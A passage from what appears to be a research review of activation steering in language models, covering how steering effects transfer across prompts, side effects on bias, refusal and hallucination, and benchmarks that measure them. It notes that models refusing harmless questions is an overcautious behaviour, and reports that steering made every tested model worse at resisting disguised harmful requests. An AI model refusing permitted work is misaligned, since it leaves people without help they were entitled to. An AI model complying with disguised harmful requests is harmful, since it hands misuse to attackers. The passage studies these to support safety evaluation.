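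Raj then built vectors for sycophancy from questions about natural language processing and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect went in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5% of that effect on the new subject.

The vectors' effects were less predictable in free text. Vectors for sycophancy still worked in both directions, but steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4. General damage to the model would also raise the score in both directions.

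Tan and colleagues kept each vector and the subject of the questions the same, but changed the system prompt or put a sentence in front of the question. For a dataset about whether the model believes humans are watching it, for example, the added sentence was "You believe you are being watched by humans" or its opposite. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it doesn't reflect that the effects were smaller on average with the new prompts, especially on Qwen.

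Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly, though the relationship was weak. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't ordinarily do.

### Steering whole summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering on a realistic writing task. They asked 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of the summaries. Most tests used 250 texts per setting.

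Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability on all three kinds of text. The task changed considerably for sentiment, because the vector came from 100 pairs of single sentences and the scientific papers averaged about 6,000 tokens. The table gives average scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, with results for prompts that asked for less or more of each property.

| Property | Strength −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Prompt for less | Prompt for more |
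|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Readability (lower scores mean easier text) | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 | 7.19 | 5.00 |

At a strength of 1, steering was about as effective as prompting. On larger models, the two methods were about equally effective overall. Toxicity hardly changed until the strength was high enough to damage the text, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid toxic language.

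At a strength of 1, steering raised average sentiment by 0.28, but scores for individual summaries varied by about 0.5 around their average. Most of that variation may reflect differences between cheerful and gloomy articles. To find out how many summaries' sentiment fell, a researcher would have to compare each one with the unsteered summary of the same article.

Braun and colleagues report that increasing the steering strength damages the output in two stages. The model first invents facts that suit the target, then repeats words associated with it. In one example, the unsteered summary reported that people had criticised the airline Finnair on social media for its response to the MH17 disaster. With positive steering at a strength of 1.5, the summary began with the claim that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Judged by a sentiment score, this steering would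 be a success even though the praise was invented.

Invented facts were more common when steering sentiment than when steering readability, and larger models tolerated stronger steering. Above a strength of 2, quality fell substantially in all models. Braun and colleagues measured quality automatically, using metrics such as repetition and overlap with a human-written summary, and acknowledge that these can miss subtle invented facts.

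Combining steering with a prompt gave the best balance between control and quality. On Gemma 3 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about ±0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone required a strength of about 1.5. Anyone crediting steering for such a result should compare it with the same prompt without steering.

### Stress tests at a fixed strength

In real use, nobody will readjust the steering strength for every new prompt. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, imitate this by choosing one strength for each method and model, then keeping it fixed while they change the conditions:

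- They give the model a role, or a rule such as always taking the side of humans.
- They relabel the answers from A and B to 1 and 2.
- They translate the questions into Chinese.
- They encode the questions in Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.
- They build the steering vector from only 5%, 10% or 15% of the original examples.

The steered model must then meet three criteria. For control, the average probability of the intended answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's, with further requirements for accuracy and consistency. For utility, accuracy on general benchmarks may fall by at most two percentage points. For robustness, the steered model must keep at least 80% of its original probability under the worst stress condition. All the tests use multiple-choice questions.

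The next table shows the probability of the intended answer for CAA and for ITI, which takes its vector from a linear classifier.

| Behaviour and model | Method | Unsteered | Steered | With a role | New labels | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 2 7B | CAA | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | ITI | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, Llama 2 7B | CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
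| | ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Refusal, Gemma 7B | CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

On hallucination, both methods looked effective under ordinary conditions, but adding a role or changing the labels removed much of the effect, and Base64 encoding lowered the score to about chance. Two other methods, based on principal component analysis, left Llama 2 7B less likely to give the intended answer than it was without steering, even under ordinary conditions.

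Ding and colleagues report verdicts on all three criteria for refusal, using CAA and ITI on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the test of control. CAA on Gemma 7B was the only one that passed the test of robustness, but this owes more to the formula than to the method. Robustness is the ratio

$$\text{retention} = \frac{P_{\text{steered, stressed}}}{P_{\text{steered, ordinary}}}$$

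With Base64, CAA's score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 on Gemma 7B (83% retention) and from 0.77 to 0.51 on Llama 2 7B (66% retention). Both scores ended up close to chance, but Gemma passed because its score was low to begin with.

Retention also leaves out the unsteered model under the same stress. A small model may be unable to read Base64 at all, in which case it will guess with or without steering. A more informative measure would be

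$$P_{\text{steered, stressed}} - P_{\text{unsteered, stressed}}$$

together with a check that the unsteered model still understands the question. The results for roles and new labels are more relevant to ordinary use than those for Base64, because the model can presumably still read the question.

Using the worst stress instead of the average is a good choice because a gain under one stress can hide a loss under another. ITI on Llama 2 13B had an average retention of 97.6% on refusal, but its worst was 65.3%. In the average, the higher score with a role offset much of the drop caused by Base64.

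### Testing and reporting variation

A researcher can take several steps to find out how far an effect extends.

A study should report the share of prompts on which the target behaviour increased, stayed the same and decreased, as well as the average effect. If the model answers in free text, this requires many answers per prompt. Suppose steering raises the success rate from 40% to 60% on every prompt, and the researcher compares five steered answers with five unsteered ones for each prompt. The steered answers will, by chance, succeed less often than the unsteered ones on about 17% of prompts.

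**Hold out whole types of prompt.** If the researcher splits questions from one template at random, the test questions share all the template's quirks. Many questions from a few templates also contain less information than their number suggests. If there are $n$ prompts, $m$ from each template, and the effects within a template have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

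independent prompts. With 500 prompts from five templates and a correlation of 0.2, that is only 24.

**It helps to vary the phrasing, system prompt and length while keeping the intervention's strength fixed.** At first, it is best to change only one at a time, so that you can tell what caused a failure. Changing the language is also useful, since Yang and colleagues found that steered answers often became less fluent and relevant outside English.

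**State where the effect was not tested.** For example, a result from single questions in English leaves open what happens in long conversations.

### When a narrow effect is enough

An effect can be useful without holding everywhere. Someone who steers a model to write more readable summaries of English news articles needs evidence that the vector works on English news articles, not on Base64. Raj makes a similar point about side effects, arguing that a claim about steering should name the abilities the researcher checked.

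A narrow claim still needs evidence about individual prompts within its range. For example, the claim that an intervention makes news summaries easier to read is doubtful if a third of them become harder to read, even if the average improves. The range also has to match how people will use the model, which is difficult to guarantee when the public can type anything.

A claim about what a direction represents is much broader than a claim that steering works on one kind of prompt. Tan and colleagues point out that success on one kind of prompt shows only that the model's response to the direction is roughly linear within a small region, which is true of almost any smooth system. If the model uses one direction for a concept everywhere, steering should also work on very different prompts. A vector that works only on news articles is therefore poor evidence that the model does this, though it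 may be a good tool for editing news summaries.

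## Which unrelated behaviours should be checked?

A steering vector can change its target behaviour on every kind of prompt and still be unusable because it changes too much else. Researchers can't test every other behaviour, so they find only the side effects they choose to test for. Many early studies checked fluency, general knowledge or neither. Later work found that an intervention can leave both intact while changing a model's biases, political answers or resistance to misuse.

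### Twenty-nine features and every test

In 2024, Anthropic chose 29 SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers tested every feature on every benchmark to see whether a feature for one topic changed the scores on another. The BBQ benchmark covered nine kinds of social bias, and a second set of multiple-choice questions covered opinions on abortion and immigration. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

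They first looked for steering strengths that did no general harm, trying nine values between −20 and 20. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell more steeply outside that range. PubMedQA gave similar results. They called this range the "sweet spot" and measured bias inside it.

As the strength of the "gender bias awareness" feature rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although texts about age don't necessarily activate the feature. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label would suggest. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, whereas the feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

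All of this happened at steering strengths that hardly affected MMLU scores, so someone who checked only general ability would have concluded that a strength of 5 was safe.

Some side effects were beneficial. Raising the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, while the model's accuracy on BBQ stayed about the same. Accuracy matters here because a model that guesses at random also looks unbiased. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also reduced bias, but may have slightly reduced accuracy.

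Anthropic listed several limits of its steering study. It covered 29 features out of millions and relied on multiple-choice questions. The researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers, which made the results noisy. They also steered the model while it read the question, not only while it answered, so steering may have changed how it understood the question. In a small preliminary experiment, prompts had side effects comparable to those of steering. This is a reason to run the same checks on prompts, because a side effect that also appears when a prompt asks for the behaviour may have little to do with the feature.

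### Close behaviours and changed conditions

The surprises in Anthropic's study came from topics fairly close to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate checks of this sort from checks of general ability, and divide specificity into three parts:

- **General specificity:** the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity:** behaviours closely related to the target stay as they were.
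- **Robust specificity:** those related behaviours also stay as they were when conditions change.

One experiment used models that refuse harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The target behaviour was answering these questions, and the related behaviour was refusing harmful requests. The changed condition was a harmful request in disguise.

One study tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most of the steered models answered more harmless questions, and most kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests. But in all 20 combinations of method and model, the steered model was worse at resisting disguised harmful requests than the unsteered one. This happened even though the examples used to build each vector included proper refusals.

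Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that disguised requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests will also make it more willing to answer disguised ones. Plainly harmful requests produce activations further from those of harmless requests, so a test that uses only plainly harmful requests will miss the problem.

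Their second experiment has the same structure. The target behaviour was answering from a supplied passage when it contradicted the model's memory. For example, the Arkansas Razorbacks won the American college basketball championship in 1994, but an edited passage named the Duke Blue Devils, so the model was meant to answer "Duke". The related behaviour was answering from memory when there was no passage. In the changed condition, the passage was about the right subject but irrelevant, such as a sentence about the 1996 champions, and the right answer was still Arkansas. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

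| Condition | Unsteered | Steered, range over five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Edited passage (target) | 35% | 52–57% |
| No passage (related behaviour) | 49% | 43–52% |
| Irrelevant passage (changed condition) | 46% | 21–25% |

The unsteered model did almost as well with an irrelevant passage as with none. Steering roughly halved its accuracy when the passage was irrelevant, presumably because the vector made it rely on whatever passage it had been given. This effect couldn't appear on questions with no passage, because the model had nothing to rely on. Tests of a related behaviour therefore need to include conditions where the intervention could disturb it.

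On Llama 3.1 8B, two of the methods for reducing refusals lowered MMLU accuracy from 55% to 48% and 47%. Goyal and Daumé count general ability as largely preserved because neither drop was statistically significant with 500 questions per test. But the lack of significance is only weak evidence that the methods left general ability intact, since the measured drops were seven and eight points.

### Social behaviour, reasoning and strength

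Siu, Crispino and colleagues (ICML 2026) built *SteeringSafety*, a wider benchmark of side effects that measures nine areas using 18 datasets. The areas are refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination (contradicting the supplied text and inventing unsupported facts), social behaviours, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. The researchers steered three models with five methods, each time trying to change one of the first five areas, and then measured all the others.

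If $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$ and $y'_d$ the steered one, both between 0 and 1, their two summary measures are

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{target}} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{others}} \left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of datasets. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts as a half. Entanglement is the typical size of the change everywhere else. They left it as a plain difference because dividing by $1 - y_d$ here too would make tiny changes look enormous on datasets where the unsteered score was already close to 100%.

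In *SteeringSafety*, steering harmed social behaviours most, with losses of up to 76%. These behaviours included sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2% whichever behaviour was steered. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left. (The abstract on the conference's website gives 21% and 19%.) Sometimes implicit bias, such as stereotyped guesses about people, fell while explicit bias, such as agreement with toxic statements, rose.

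A reasoning benchmark is a poor test for other side effects if reasoning is robust, but Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found large losses on such a benchmark in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that takes a request such as "be funny", selects several SAE features and sets how far to change each one. They used 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, and had the models reason in writing before answering. An LLM judge scored the target behaviour and the coherence of the reasoning from 1 to 5.

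| Model | Method | Target behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neither | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Neither | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

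Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the request. When Auto Steer made the 8B model more "educational", its accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what guessing would give on questions with four options. When the model was steered to be concise, its accuracy was 60.8%. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark its final choice. But they found that such answers were usually incoherent as well.

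They conclude that simple prompting gives the best balance between changing the target behaviour and avoiding harm. Prompting did the least harm, but it also had almost no effect on the 70B model, where it raised the target behaviour by only 0.02. A fairer comparison would weaken Auto Steer until it changed the behaviour as little as the prompt did, and then compare the harm. They tested Auto Steer only at its default strength and acknowledge that weaker steering might have done less harm.

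Steering strength probably also explains much of the disagreement between the two studies about reasoning. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. When they dropped this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried to limit side effects by steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those the intervention was meant for. This mostly gave a better trade-off between effectiveness and side effects, but it failed for bias because questions about bias looked too much like ordinary prompts, so the steering was applied when it shouldn't have been.

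The studies also used different kinds of steering directions. Auto Steer changes several SAE features at once, while none of the five methods in *SteeringSafety* uses an SAE.

### SteerScope: efficacy against damage

A method tested at one strength can look harmless because it was weak or effective because it was strong. Yang and colleagues avoided this in SteerScope, their 2026 evaluation of 23 methods, by measuring each adjustable method across its whole range of strengths. Its 15 metrics cover the following questions:

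| Question | What SteerScope measures |
|---|---|
| Does the target concept appear? | The AxBench concept rating |
| Is the language intact? | Fluency |
| Does the model keep its abilities? | Relevance to the instruction, exact instruction following, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics |
| Is it still safe and reliable? | Compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, two measures of social bias, truthfulness |
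| Does the effect survive in other languages? | Share of the English improvement that remains |
| How much does the method depend on its examples? | Results with fewer examples and with different ones |

Eleven of these metrics concern side effects. To combine them, let $y_j(\alpha)$ be the score on metric $j$ at steering strength $\alpha$, arranged so that higher is better, and let $r_j$ be the width of its scale. The composite damage is

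$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{y_j(0) - y_j(\alpha)}{r_j}$$

A value of 0.10 means that the metrics got worse by an average of ten percentage points of their scales.

Each strength then gives one point on a graph of concept rating against $D$, and the points for a method form a curve. One method clearly beats another only if it has a point with more of the concept and less damage. No activation method beat ordinary prompting in this way on either model.

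A-PSR, however, which learns how strongly to steer each token and acts at every layer, put more of the concept into the text than prompting did. On Gemma 2 9B it raised the rating by 1.30 points out of 2, at a composite damage of 0.12. Someone who needs a very strong effect might accept that damage. Methods that trained their intervention generally had better curves than those that computed a direction from activation statistics or took it from an SAE.

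The SAE features did worse than prompting. On 50 of the concepts, with English prompts and Gemma 2 9B, they raised the concept rating by 0.20 and lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.30, while prompting raised the concept rating by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04. Yang and colleagues chose the features by their labels or by how well each feature detected the concept. Filtering by output score would probably have improved the results.

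Some of the lost relevance results from what the method trained the model to do, rather than from damage in the usual sense. Yang and colleagues reused AxBench's instructions, which call for text that includes the concept even if the result doesn't fit the question. Goyal and Daumé argue more broadly that such benchmarks don't clearly define specificity. That criticism doesn't apply to the mathematics or knowledge scores, since nobody wanted those to fall.

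SteerScope also compares how much data the methods need. With only a few of the 144 labelled examples for each concept, difference in means kept a fairly large share of the effect it had with all of them, whereas A-PSR needed many more. But with 24 examples on Gemma 2 2B, difference in means produced an average overall gain of only 0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.039 between different sets of 24. The gain therefore depended heavily on which examples the researcher drew.

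### Why efficacy and side effects rise together

For small interventions, some simple algebra explains the trade-off. Let $B_j$ be the score for behaviour $j$ and $\nabla B_j$ its sensitivity to each entry of the activations. Adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ changes the score by about $\alpha\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\nabla B_j$, so the side effect relative to the intended effect is

$$\frac{\Delta B_j}{\Delta B_{\text{target}}} \approx \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\nabla B_j}{\mathbf{v}\cdot\nabla B_{\text{target}}}$$

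The strength cancels out. Halving it halves the side effect and the intended effect together, and only a different direction can improve the ratio.

Real models seem to follow this pattern fairly well at moderate strengths. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had a judge score 67 behaviours in every answer. At strengths that left the text intact, they found only minor departures from straight lines.

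In Anthropic's study, MMLU accuracy fell only slightly up to a steering strength of 5 and then fell quickly, so limiting the strength can prevent most of the loss. The same limit did not prevent the rise in age bias, which already appeared within the "sweet spot".

Side effects that depend on the intervention's direction can also be improvements. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions on Gemma 2 2B raised MMLU accuracy, and that reversing the direction removed the gains or turned them into losses. A general disturbance would be unlikely to help in only one direction. Researchers should report such gains too, because they are unintended.

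### Damage in other languages

Side effects can grow even when the target effect doesn't. Yang and colleagues kept the strength of each method fixed and repeated the English prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The next table shows changes on Gemma 2 2B relative to the unsteered model in the same language. All three ratings run from 0 to 2, and the non-English figures are averages over the four languages.

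| Method | Concept gained, English | Other languages | Relevance lost, English | Other languages | Fluency lost, English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
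| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

With difference in means, the concept appeared as often in Korean as in English, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. A researcher who checked only the target behaviour in Korean would have reported that the method transfers perfectly. Of the 13 methods with a reasonably large effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in other languages and nine lost more fluency. FLAS, which uses one trained network to steer towards any concept, was unusual in losing more than half of its effect.

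Prompting also reduced relevance more outside English, so some of the extra damage probably occurs because the model is weaker in those languages. Prompting still reduced relevance much less than most kinds of steering did.

### Choosing the checks

A list of checks needs to cover at least general ability, fluency, the behaviours closest to the target, and safety. For a feature meant to make answers more polite, it might look like this:

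| Area | Possible checks |
|---|---|
| General ability | Mathematics problems and factual questions, with the reasoning written out |
| Fluency | A judge's rating, the share of broken answers, average length |
| Closest behaviours | Agreeing with false statements, apologising, hedging, avoiding criticism |
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, in plain and in unusual wording |

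General ability is the easiest area to check because good benchmarks already exist. At least one should require the model to write at length, because much of the damage that Sprejer and colleagues found was in the written reasoning. A model that outputs only an answer letter has little chance to show such damage.

Almost any list of checks should include answer length. When Ong and colleagues analysed all their side effects together, about 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering made answers either more elaborate or more terse. A politeness feature that adds three sentences to every answer may also raise the scores for helpfulness and detail. However, length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects they measured.

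The behaviours closest to the target are the hardest to choose. One approach is to include behaviours that are easily confused with it. For example, a model that has become submissive might be rated as highly for politeness as one that has become polite, so the list needs a test that tells them apart, such as whether the model still corrects a user's mistake. Another approach is to consider what the target behaviour protects against. If changing a feature reduces needless refusals, the researcher should check whether the model still refuses when it needs to.

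Choosing the behaviours whose steering vectors point in the most similar directions works badly. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. A low similarity to the refusal direction did not mean that steering would leave refusals unchanged. Part of the problem is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like these.

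Side effects are also common enough that a short list will miss many. Between a third and a half of all pairs of behaviours were linked, so steering towards one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. Most changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so pushing the activations was not enough by itself to cause these changes. Researchers should run the same checks on comparison directions to see whether this is also true of the model they are studying.

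The prompts have to give each behaviour a chance to appear. Ong and colleagues used six sets of prompts, including coding tasks, angry customers, creative writing and borderline requests. Changing a politeness feature might not affect answers about geography but still stop the model from telling a programmer that the code is wrong.

All the checks should use the strength at which the researcher claims the target effect. Reporting efficacy at a strength of 8 and no drop in MMLU scores at a strength of 3 would be misleading.

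Checking more behaviours produces more false alarms. Anthropic's 29 features and 11 kinds of bias make 319 combinations. If steering had no effect on any of them, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 16. Ong and colleagues addressed this problem with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects below 5%. With a short list of behaviours, repeating any surprising result on new prompts is a similar safeguard.

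However carefully someone chooses the list, it reflects what that person thought might go wrong, and finding effects that nobody listed takes other methods.

### Composite scores and their weights

A single damage score makes interventions easy to rank, but the ranking depends on how much weight each check gets. Suppose intervention A lowers a model's general knowledge score by ten points and its safety score by one, while intervention B lowers them by two and six. With equal weights, B looks better because its average loss is 4 points and A's is 5.5. If safety counts three times as much as knowledge, A looks better because its average loss is 3.25 points and B's is 5.

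Weighting every metric equally is also a choice, and its effect depends on how the researcher divides up the list. SteerScope has two metrics for social bias and one for mathematics, so bias counts twice as much. A composite can also hide a severe failure in one behaviour. If compliance with harmful requests rose from 5% to 60% and the other ten metrics didn't change, $D$ would be only 0.05. Because $D$ adds gains and losses, an improvement in truthfulness can cancel a loss in mathematics.

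To see how much the weights mattered, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of them and recalculated $D$ for every method and strength. When all sets of weights were equally likely, 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger had no competitor that beat prompting on both efficacy and damage. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. The conclusion about prompting is therefore fairly safe, although it may not hold for someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage.

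The ranking of the methods is less certain, because different side-effect metrics ranked them differently, especially on the smaller model. The rate of refusing harmless requests was weakly or negatively correlated with most of the other metrics, possibly because a badly damaged model rarely produces a refusal.

Siu and colleagues square each change, average the squares and take the square root, so gains and losses can't cancel and large changes count for more. One change of 30 points among nine datasets gives an entanglement of 10 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average. But they also divide effectiveness by entanglement, and this ratio favours weak interventions. An intervention that achieves 2% of the possible improvement and changes the other behaviours by 0.2 points gets a ratio of 10, twice that of one that achieves 50% and changes the others by 10 points. The method LAT had a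 ratio of 8.4 for steering against bias on Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the highest in the study, although no intervention against bias achieved 20% of the possible improvement.

Raj avoids weights by setting a limit that every benchmark must meet. If $\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, the rule is

$$\mathrm{LCB}_{95}\left[\Delta A_k\right] \geq -\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } k$$

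where LCB is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss. A gain on one benchmark can't pay for a loss on another. The rule also puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a small, noisy test makes an intervention more likely to fail. Under the usual significance test, it makes damage more likely to go unnoticed.

Raj limited how far scores could fall on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense, chose the most effective intervention strength within that limit, and then tested it on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the interventions still had a clear effect on the target behaviour and stayed within the limit. That share rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with a limit of five.

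The low figure for the one-point limit may be partly due to the size of the tests. Suppose steering changes 10% of a model's answers, half for the better and half for the worse, so that its true loss is zero. With 1,500 questions, the lower end of the interval would typically be about 1.5 points below zero, and the intervention would fail the one-point limit. A limit is useful only if the test is large enough to show that a harmless intervention meets it.

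Raj found that some interventions that satisfied the rule still made the model worse at school mathematics problems or at predicting ordinary text, neither of which the rule protected.

### How much damage is acceptable?

Many steering experiments, like the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, test a hypothesis and are not meant to produce a usable model. In these experiments, researchers can reasonably tolerate damage to the model that would be unacceptable in a product. Anthropic's call for careful evaluation concerns steered models intended for deployment.

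This reply works when the damage couldn't have produced the result, as with the bridge. General confusion could also explain refusals, mistakes or overlooked rules, so a hypothesis about any of these needs the same checks as a product. Suppose a researcher thinks a feature represents carelessness with numbers, and steering with it lowers a model's arithmetic score from 90% to 60%. If its scores in spelling, grammar and history fall just as far, the experiment provides very little evidence that the feature has to do with numbers in particular.

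Side effects can also be evidence about what a feature represents. Steering with the feature for opposition to abortion moved answers about immigration by more than 20%, which is a problem for anyone who wants to change only the model's answers about abortion. It also suggests that the label is too narrow and that the direction may have more to do with conservative politics in general. A researcher could test this by steering with the same feature on questions about taxes or gun laws.

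## How can side effects that nobody thought to test be found?

Steering with a feature for insults seemed to turn one model's answer against a ban on leaf blowers. Someone has to read the replies to notice this, since probably none of the 11 side-effect metrics that Yang and colleagues used would have shown it. However, one pair of replies isn't enough to show that the change was more than chance.

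To find unexpected side effects reliably, researchers need to search without a fixed list of effects and then test what they find on new data. Some have automated this process for other kinds of intervention. Others have tried to forecast side effects before steering.

### Proposing differences, then testing them

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare the free text that a model writes before and after an intervention. Their pipeline has six steps:

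1. Sort a large collection of prompts into groups on similar subjects.
2. Have both models answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings.
3. Split the prompts in each group into one part for finding differences and another for testing them.
4. Show a strong language model 20 answers from each model, taken from the first part, and ask it to describe how they differ.
5. Give that description to a cheaper language model, along with one answer at a time from the second part. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
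6. Keep the description if the ratings separate the two models better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of descriptions tested.

The measure of separation is AUROC, here the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed one. With $N$ ratings, half for each model, the lowest significant value is about

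$$0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where $z$ depends on how strict the test is. For the strictest threshold among 135 descriptions, $z$ is about 3.4, so a description needs an AUROC of 0.72 with 80 ratings but only 0.60 with 400.

This use of a language model is safer than asking it whether an answer is polite or biased, because the pipeline knows which model wrote each answer and can check the rater's guesses. A poor rater will miss real differences, but it can't easily confirm false ones, since it would have to guess correctly which model wrote answers it has never seen.

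However, a description can pass the test even if part of it is false. If a description mentions both a ruder tone and more lists, the lists alone may be enough to tell the models apart. Pope and colleagues also have a language model summarise the surviving descriptions as themes, but don't test the themes separately.

### Recovering planted changes

Pope and colleagues checked the pipeline by planting known changes. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power. They used 36 personas, four times each, and looked for each persona using prompts about the other 35. For example, when asked about same-sex attraction, the "Hindu" model wrote about the Vedas and dharma, and the pipeline's description mentioned a Hindu perspective.

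In every run, at least one of the 35 groups of prompts produced a description that matched the planted persona. This standard is lenient, because if the model that judged the matches wrongly accepted only 5% of descriptions, 83% of runs would pass by chance. The average share of groups that revealed the persona, 65%, is more informative. The share ranged from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, a view that the model rarely expressed even when instructed to.

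These were also large changes. The descriptions separated the two models with an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 or less for the real interventions that Pope and colleagues studied next. The check therefore shows that the pipeline can find and name obvious changes, but it is weaker evidence that the pipeline can do the same for subtle ones.

### Three real interventions

Pope and colleagues then tested three changes to models' weights. Distillation trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, knowledge editing altered ten facts in Llama 3 8B, and unlearning trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

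| Intervention | Statements about personality and values (135 tested) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50 tested) | Questions about misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected, but it also rejected harmful ideas more consistently and more often described itself as an AI without personal goals. Pope and colleagues used 400 ratings per description for unlearning, compared with 120 for distillation and 200 for knowledge editing, so a weak test doesn't explain the low counts for unlearning.

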